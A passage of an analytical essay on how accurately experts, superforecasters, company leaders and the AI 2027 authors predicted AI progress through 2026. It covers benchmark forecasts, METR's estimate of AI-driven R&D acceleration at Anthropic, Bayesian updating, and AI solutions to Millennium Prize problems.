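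Some of the remaining questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the outcome should show a bigger difference in accuracy between the two groups than most of the questions resolved so far.

### What AI enthusiasts expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Almost three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They were not typical experts or superforecasters. Their forecasts of benchmark scores were much better than those in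 the earlier contests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
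| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. More than a third of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and across the five benchmarks combined, about 81% of those ranges did. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later.

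Some of this accuracy was luck. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced o3, which by the company's own measurement raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median roughly 30% below the final result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The near-perfect overall median may come partly from these two errors cancelling out. The tests were also not entirely fixed, since the maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.

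The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their written explanations, some respondents thought the test looked hard and didn't work out where the existing trend would lead. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would alarm people. On SWE-bench Verified, the respondents forecast too high. They knew that companies trained their models with that benchmark in mind and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the halfway point, so they forecast a result close to the maximum, but the actual score was lower.

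Their forecasts of what AI would do outside the tests were worse. The median respondent expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals included that figure. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the true value at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion. The rest of the error arose because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

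However, respondents overestimated public concern, perhaps because they think about AI much more than most people do. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in the autonomous behaviour rating, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose, for a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much. But many respondents had doubted that AI could give useful help to a novice trying to make such weapons, and Epoch AI notes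 that superforecasters and biology experts also underestimated this ability in another study.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP is well suited to comparing experts, superforecasters and members of the public because it asks them all the same questions. Most of its forecasts for 2026 are for the end of the year, but AI has already exceeded several of them.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

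That miss is less impressive than the dates suggest. LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems regularly, and a reader of the Institute's article pointed out that this set had only 15 hard ones. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five problems, while the experts' median corresponds to about two. When the panel began its forecasts, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A different set of problems could easily have produced a lower score. The record is also unclear, since Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure.

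FrontierMath has several hundred problems, so its scores depend less on any single problem. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was more optimistic than most. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his forecast, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The difference may be partly due to how prominently their survey displayed the jump that o3 had just made. The respondents had less experience and older information, but they did better than most of a panel that Institute staff had selected for expertise or forecasting skill.

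Todd thinks he made two mistakes that others probably shared. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score goes from 2% to 4% in six months and progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the score will double again to 8% in the next six, not rise to 6% as a naive forecaster might expect. Growth slows only as the score approaches 100%.

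In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the panel expected by December had happened in less than three weeks.

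The panel also forecast the year in which the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. METR originally estimated that the 50% horizon doubles every seven months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it would rise from Mythos's 3.1 hours to eight in less than ten months, or by about March 2027. The superforecasters' date therefore looks late, but less so than the experts'.

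Superforecasters in the panel have already underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion, could prove too high.

### How much better were the AI experts?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, and only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. Todd judged his own forecasts along with everyone else's and chose which questions to include, often after he knew the answers. This selection is likely to exaggerate the errors, because questions on which AI surprised people make better stories. He reports his own worst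 failures but doesn't calculate an accuracy score for any group.

The Persuasion Tournament supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but LEAP's evidence is more mixed. At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups gave similar answers to most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By the following spring, the superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts on the time horizon for 2026 and two years ahead on the eight-hour date. The superforecasters may have learned from their poor results in 2022, or this may be a quirk of one benchmark.

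The experts' advantage therefore depends mainly on the four AI questions in the Persuasion Tournament, which are too few to be conclusive. If the two groups were equally good and each question were an independent coin toss, one group or the other would still win all four one time in eight. The questions also weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all of them.

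"Expert" and "superforecaster" may also be the wrong categories, because predicting AI progress plausibly requires knowing about both the latest models and the usual mistakes in forecasting. The contests have mostly compared people who were selected for one or the other. Some of the best benchmark forecasts came from people who both followed AI closely and regularly forecast its progress, such as Steinhardt in 2022 and the users of Metaculus. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting professionally, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. These people chose to take part, however, so they may have been unusually good forecasters to begin with.

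Getting larger samples will require recording forecasts and checking them against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the accuracy of AI systems as forecasters. The best of them are now about as accurate as the superforecasters' median, so the next comparison may need to include AI systems as a third group.

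The evidence favours AI experts for questions about next year's benchmarks, though not by enough to justify ignoring superforecasters. In the Persuasion Tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Choosing the best group over the worst improved accuracy by less than a fifth as much. But combining forecasts would not have fixed the ones about AI progress, because AI experts and superforecasters were wrong in the same direction.

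## How accurate were the people who expected the fastest progress?

AI experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, so people who expected faster progress ought to have done better. The best-known forecasts of faster progress come from the leaders of AI companies and from *AI 2027*. Both sources gave some dates that were too early, and Elon Musk has done so for years. But many of their recent errors were a matter of months, and a few events came sooner than even these forecasts predicted.

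### Six predictions by company leaders

Each prediction below has a deadline and an outcome that people can check. Most come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series in which Taylor collects forecasts and grades old ones.

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
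| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry, closer at Anthropic |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's coding-agent projects in 12 to 18 months | Late 2026 | Probably right, judging by other labs |
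| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within a year | July 2026 | Right, or a few months late |
| OpenAI | 2025 | "Very small discoveries" by AI in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | End of 2026 | Far too cautious |

OpenAI's prediction is the most surprising of the six because it was too cautious, even though critics often accuse the company of hype. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem more than a year before it had expected its systems to make significant discoveries.

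The accuracy of Amodei's prediction depends heavily on the measure. Taylor marks it false, and later public estimates put AI's share of code at major companies at only around 25% to 30%. But Anthropic's developers later reported producing eight times as much code as before AI agents. Even if they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI would account for seven-eighths of the total, or about 88%. Taylor, however, doesn't think the number of lines is a relevant measure.

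Two bolder predictions will soon be tested. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure". Anthropic expected "powerful AI", which it described as matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and working alone for days or weeks, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn Anthropic's prediction into a testable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

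### Why scorekeepers reach opposite verdicts

Todd judges that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He writes that you would have done pretty well if you had assumed that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher picture. By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five forecasts and marked only one correct, a bet on an Olympiad gold medal made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company. Musk, Altman and Amodei made three of the four incorrect forecasts.

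Both verdicts can be right. Suppose a company leader predicts that five things will happen within six months, and they happen after 6, 8, 12, 15 and 18 months. All five fit Todd's rule, but four happened after the deadline, so the leader's hit rate is 20%.

The choice of predictions matters as much as the scoring. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 statements made by 30 people since 1950, including six by Musk. It includes only failures, so we can't use it to measure how often anyone is right. All but two of the 44 were too optimistic, partly because people who expect an event decades too late have no deadline to miss. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor marks this false, though OpenAI published its solution less than nine months after the deadline. The AI researchers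 whose median date was 2054 were off by 28 years, but a list of missed deadlines excludes their forecast because the event came early.

Graders also decide what counts as success. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. Those figures show that hospitals still needed radiologists, but they don't show whether software could read scans as well as radiologists did.

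Altman's prediction could be judged right or wrong for a similar reason. By September 2025 Anthropic was earning more than $500 million a year from a single coding agent, and a generous judge might say that agent had joined the workforce. But general-purpose agents that could do things like book a trip struggled to find users.

Todd's finding covers only the last 18 months, and he doesn't list the statements behind it. Musk's earlier predictions, such as a million robotaxis by 2020, missed by years. It's also unclear how to apply Todd's finding to longer forecasts. AGI that leaders expect in three years would take three to four if they are late by up to a year however far ahead they forecast, but it could take up to nine if the delay grows with the forecast and things take up to three times as long as they say.

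### How AI 2027 has fared

Company leaders seldom give enough detail for a fuller test, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) deliberately does. Published in April 2025, the scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The authors later added a note that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A timeline with a long tail can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability after that year.

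In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions from the scenario with what had happened. For each one they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Their headline figure of about 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction, such as revenue. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want those to dominate. By July, with more data, they had raised the headline figure to about 75%. The 70–90% that Todd quotes is their range from August, and it depends on which measures they include and how they average them.

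At 75% of the scenario's pace, a year of real progress covers nine months of the scenario. The scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. If reality keeps lagging by the same proportion, the takeoff would run from March 2027 to spring 2028 at 90% of the scenario's pace, and from October 2027 to spring 2029 at 70%. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which made their own adjusted dates up to a year later.

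| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Top company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Top company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Top company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

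Revenue is further ahead of the scenario than any other measure. The scenario projected that the leading company would be bringing in $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic passed that figure months early.

Their descriptions of 2025 also hold up well. They expected personal assistants that could order a meal but had few regular users. They also expected coding agents that impressed people in demonstrations and changed how programmers worked, despite doing some tasks badly. Some of their other correct predictions were easy to make. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

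In August the group said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. In the scenario, AI became a much more prominent public concern, but the survey they had chosen to track this showed no increase. They think AI has become more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. They also expected China to have merged its main AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of either. They estimated that the best Chinese models would trail by about six months, which was close to the gap of about four months found in one comparison.

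Averages such as 75% hide how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the scenario. In February, the authors estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was roughly what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start. They had since lowered their estimate of the starting speedup, so this measure was well behind schedule even though revenue was ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record too. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of the series' eight major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

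### titotal's critique of the model

Alongside the story, the authors published a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 titotal attacked it in detail. One of the main targets was a version that extrapolated METR's time horizons on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for all the doublings, including the first, has a limit:

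T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With a first doubling of six months, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at an hour or a thousandth of a second. titotal objected that the early date came from the shape of the curve, and that past data gave little reason to prefer that shape. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had shared didn't match their model, and that the model's predicted dates were years later than the story's.

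The authors conceded the error in the graph. Lifland responded to the criticism of the dates by saying that the model still gave a chance of about 25% to 40% that superhuman coders would arrive by the end of 2027, although its medians were 2029 and 2030. The authors defended a faster-than-exponential curve by arguing that an AI able to do everything a person can would have no limit on the length of the tasks it could complete, so its time horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling allows. They still considered their forecast the best available and challenged critics to produce a better one.

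titotal was right that a curve which must reach infinity within a few years is weak evidence for an early date. The authors' argument shows that growth should speed up eventually, but not that it has already begun to, or that 10% is the right figure. Correcting the graph does improve the scenario's grade, however. METR's 80% time horizon had moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a real run of the model.

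### The authors' own dates

The group replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

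On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) then moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the group moved them slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all expected that milestone during 2027. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was an estimate that METR had published five days earlier.

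### What METR found at Anthropic

For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

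The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates for its released and unreleased models by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio of the newer rate to the older one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

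Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, you could argue that the only change of pace was a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model.

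METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It credits AI with about 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold pace, or about 0.7, which is roughly how Lifland and colleagues arrive at the 1.7-fold speed-up they attribute to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The speed-up put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, when it had recently been behind. In 2025 the group had moved its forecast dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less, and it was wrong to do so if METR is right.

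Other close observers were surprised too. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Suppose more computing power and better methods normally each contribute half of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5 to double the total, so they must improve three times as fast. But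 finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays on trend, output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about both steps, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the present figure to perhaps ten times.

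In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported a twelvefold speed-up from the latest internal model. The agreement is striking, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and earlier such self-reports were unreliable.

### Two routes to 2027 or 2028

Lifland and colleagues checked their new dates with several simple extrapolations. One concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. They estimate how good AI is at this now, assume it keeps improving at the recent pace without speeding up further, and calculate when a company could do without its human researchers. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty about the inputs. The result depends heavily on the recent pace. If progress fell back to its historical rate, improvement that would have taken ten months would take about 19, and the September 2027 estimate would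 move to the middle of 2028.

Another route extrapolates how much faster people say AI makes them. Kokotajlo's August inputs, which were for the easier milestone of the automated coder, show how it works:

1. AI makes coding twice as fast today, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. The gain doubles every five months. Anthropic's staff surveys implied about two months, but Kokotajlo allowed for an unusually large jump with Mythos and for colleagues' more cautious views.
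3. An automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The starting value matters less than the doubling time. If AI made coding only 1.3 times as fast today, the forecast date would be about nine months later, whereas a doubling time of ten months instead of five would make it 21 months later. The November version of this method, which forecasts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, gives mid-2028. That is later than most of the group's other results, even though the authors warn that self-reports may be too optimistic.

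These methods are not independent confirmations. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and all assume that a recent trend will continue.

### How firm is the new forecast?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI, a judgement METR called a guess.

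Another possible explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments (Tadepalli 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments, and a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing power for experiments stays on trend, but only three times the labour if that computing power also triples. In the second case, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The result depends on how much computing power Anthropic gave its researchers, which isn't public.

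A survey at OpenAI also casts doubt on the largest reported gains. Its median researcher would give up about 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. But the two companies may differ, and GPT-5.2 is itself useful, so the OpenAI answers understate the gain over having no AI.

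The revised model may still contain the flaw that made the August model fail. Lifland and colleagues kept the August model but discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate, which removed more than 96% of the runs in Kokotajlo's version. The remaining runs give a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. They published within a week of METR's report and could not determine why their model had failed. If its structure was wrong, selecting runs that match one new number won't fix it. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, and they still point to 2027 or 2028.

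Tadepalli also points out that METR studied AI research, where computers can run and score many of the experiments. Someone could accept the whole report and still doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to systems that beat experts at everything. They might think AI will struggle to learn other kinds of work because the data are scarce or success is hard to measure.

Finally, the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group is urging companies and governments to agree on one. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, should give 45% overall. If a slowdown happens, 2027 could pass without the milestone and the forecast would remain untested.

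## What should a forecaster conclude from being surprised?

A forecaster is surprised when something happens that they thought was unlikely. METR's November estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, because under their most aggressive model such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance. They changed their forecast dates within a week. A surprise like this should change an AGI forecast, but only to the extent that the event is relevant to AGI.

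### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is following either a fast trend or a slow one, and gives the fast trend a 30% chance. AI has a 50% chance of reaching a certain benchmark score this year on the fast trend and a 7% chance on the slow one. AI then reaches the score.

The forecaster had given this result a total probability of about 20%, with 15 percentage points from the fast trend (0.3 × 0.5) and about 5 from the slow one (0.7 × 0.07). Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the fast trend's new probability is its share of that total, 0.15 / 0.199, or about 75%.

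The effect of a surprise on an AGI forecast depends on a separate judgement about how much the trend matters. The table compares two forecasters who differ only in that judgement.

| View of the trend | AGI by 2035 if fast | AGI by 2035 if slow | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matters a great deal | 60% | 10% | 25% | 48% |
| It matters little | 30% | 20% | 23% | 28% |

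Someone might hold the second view because they think AGI requires a discovery about memory or robotics that could come at any time. The benchmark result surprised both forecasters equally, and they learned the same thing about the trend from it, but one nearly doubled their forecast while the other barely changed theirs.

The fast trend became more probable because it made the score about seven times as likely as the slow trend did. The size of that change doesn't depend on how improbable the score was overall. If both trends had given the score a 7% chance, the result would have been more surprising, but the forecaster would have learned nothing about which trend was right. When every explanation the forecaster has considered makes the outcome extremely unlikely, they have probably left one out and should look for it.

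### What forecasters expected of mathematics

Mathematics is the best real case to study because several groups had forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem. Most were asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Only one had been solved before 2026. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the panel's forecasts, and Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gives those of a small group of its users.

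| Who | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
| 14 Metaculus users, January 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem independently, with journal publication | 39% before 2030; median December 2033 |
| LEAP experts, August–September 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
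| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | Same as LEAP | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | Solve a Millennium problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| 17 Metaculus users, June 2026 | Same as in January 2025 | 26.5% before 2030; median December 2035 |

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, or about a century of combined running time, at a cost of millions of dollars. In October the company released another 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics. A machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers and another Millennium Prize Problem, followed in November. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found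 it using Claude, according to Kanjilal's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* (2026).

The forecasts look worse than they were because some questions had demanding rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute confirms the solution. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took about seven years to confirm the one earlier solution. A solution published in September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028. The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will get a good Brier score, and Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect one, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", but it would also score well under LEAP's rules.

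The experts' 20% for 2030 is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on whether they knew about the two-year wait. Panellists who knew were forecasting a solution by the end of 2028, followed by prompt acceptance, while those who hadn't noticed it were forecasting a solution by the end of 2030 and were considerably more surprised in September.

Mayland knew the rule and still gave 2030 twice the probability that the experts did. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. LEAP found that panellists with high forecasts often cited this statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert preferred the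 view of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI contributing anything serious. Hassabis was roughly right about the date and apparently right about the problem, but he was wrong about which company it would be.

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities relied on the historical record, which was one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 18%, whoever finds it. But the rate comes from mathematicians working without capable AI, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a new kind of solver would succeed. Forecasters who used it were assuming that AI would not change the rate, which was what they needed to estimate.

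Forecasters also had warnings in the months before September. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions they had kept private. OpenAI said its AI had solved six (Anthropic, 2026). Yet by June the median forecast on the Metaculus question was two years later than it had been in January 2025. So few people were answering that the change may only reflect changes in who answered.

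### Does success in mathematics show generality?

AGI requires competence across most cognitive work, so the mathematical results matter to an AGI forecast only if the abilities behind them are general.

The case that they are begins with what sceptics said a machine would need. LEAP's low forecasters wrote that Millennium problems demanded "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or "truly out of the box thinking", and several thought AI would need entirely new architectures. These were claims about reasoning in general, and many people give the same reasons for doubting that language models can lead to AGI. A year later, language models had produced the proofs. The ability also extends beyond a few company projects. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old student solved combinatorial conjectures in November with AI software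 she ran from her laptop.

The case against generality starts from how unusual mathematics is. A computer can check a proof step by step, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from each one. Few jobs allow this. In Howlett's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, a mathematician compares the Navier–Stokes result to the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997. People had long treated chess as a test of intelligence, but Deep Blue could win without being able to do anything else. The comparison understates the range of today's language models, which also write software and draft contracts. Still, Deep Blue's victory shows that a task can be very hard for people yet require only some of their abilities.

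Proving theorems is also only part of mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April 2026, the mathematician David Bessis argued that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it", because mathematicians' real product is understanding. People also still do some of the most important work. VentureBeat notes that human researchers choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. The originality of the Navier–Stokes solution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. This dispute leads Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, to ask what counts as an AI discovery.

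The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts part of this objection. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers, and one of their results is an algorithm that is faster than the standard one by too little to matter in practice. But he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find uses for them, unless people leave that job to AI as well (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). If AI learned to pick worthwhile problems and explain its results, little of Bessis's objection would remain. Both skills are harder to check than a proof, so progress on them would be better evidence of generality than another famous theorem.

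The results are strong evidence that language models can have original ideas, but weak evidence about whether they can remember last month's work, use a cluttered screen or wire a house. How much the results should change someone's AGI forecast depends on why that person was surprised. For example, two people might both have given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by now and a 30% chance that current methods would soon handle most desk work. If they had different reasons for the 7%, they may need to revise the 30% by different amounts.

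- One thought mathematics needed the same creativity as other hard work. This person gave the solution a 14% chance if current methods are that general and 4% if they are not. After the result, their 30% should become 60%.
- The other thought mathematics was a special case because computers can check proofs. This person gave the solution an 8.4% chance if current methods are general and 6.4% if not. Their 30% should become only 36%.

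Some sceptics said in 2025 that AI could not think creatively, and concluded that it could not solve such problems and that AGI was distant. They should therefore change their minds about both conclusions. Someone who always expected AI to succeed at mathematics before other fields can reasonably change their AGI forecast much less.

### Can a good forecaster predict the next revision?

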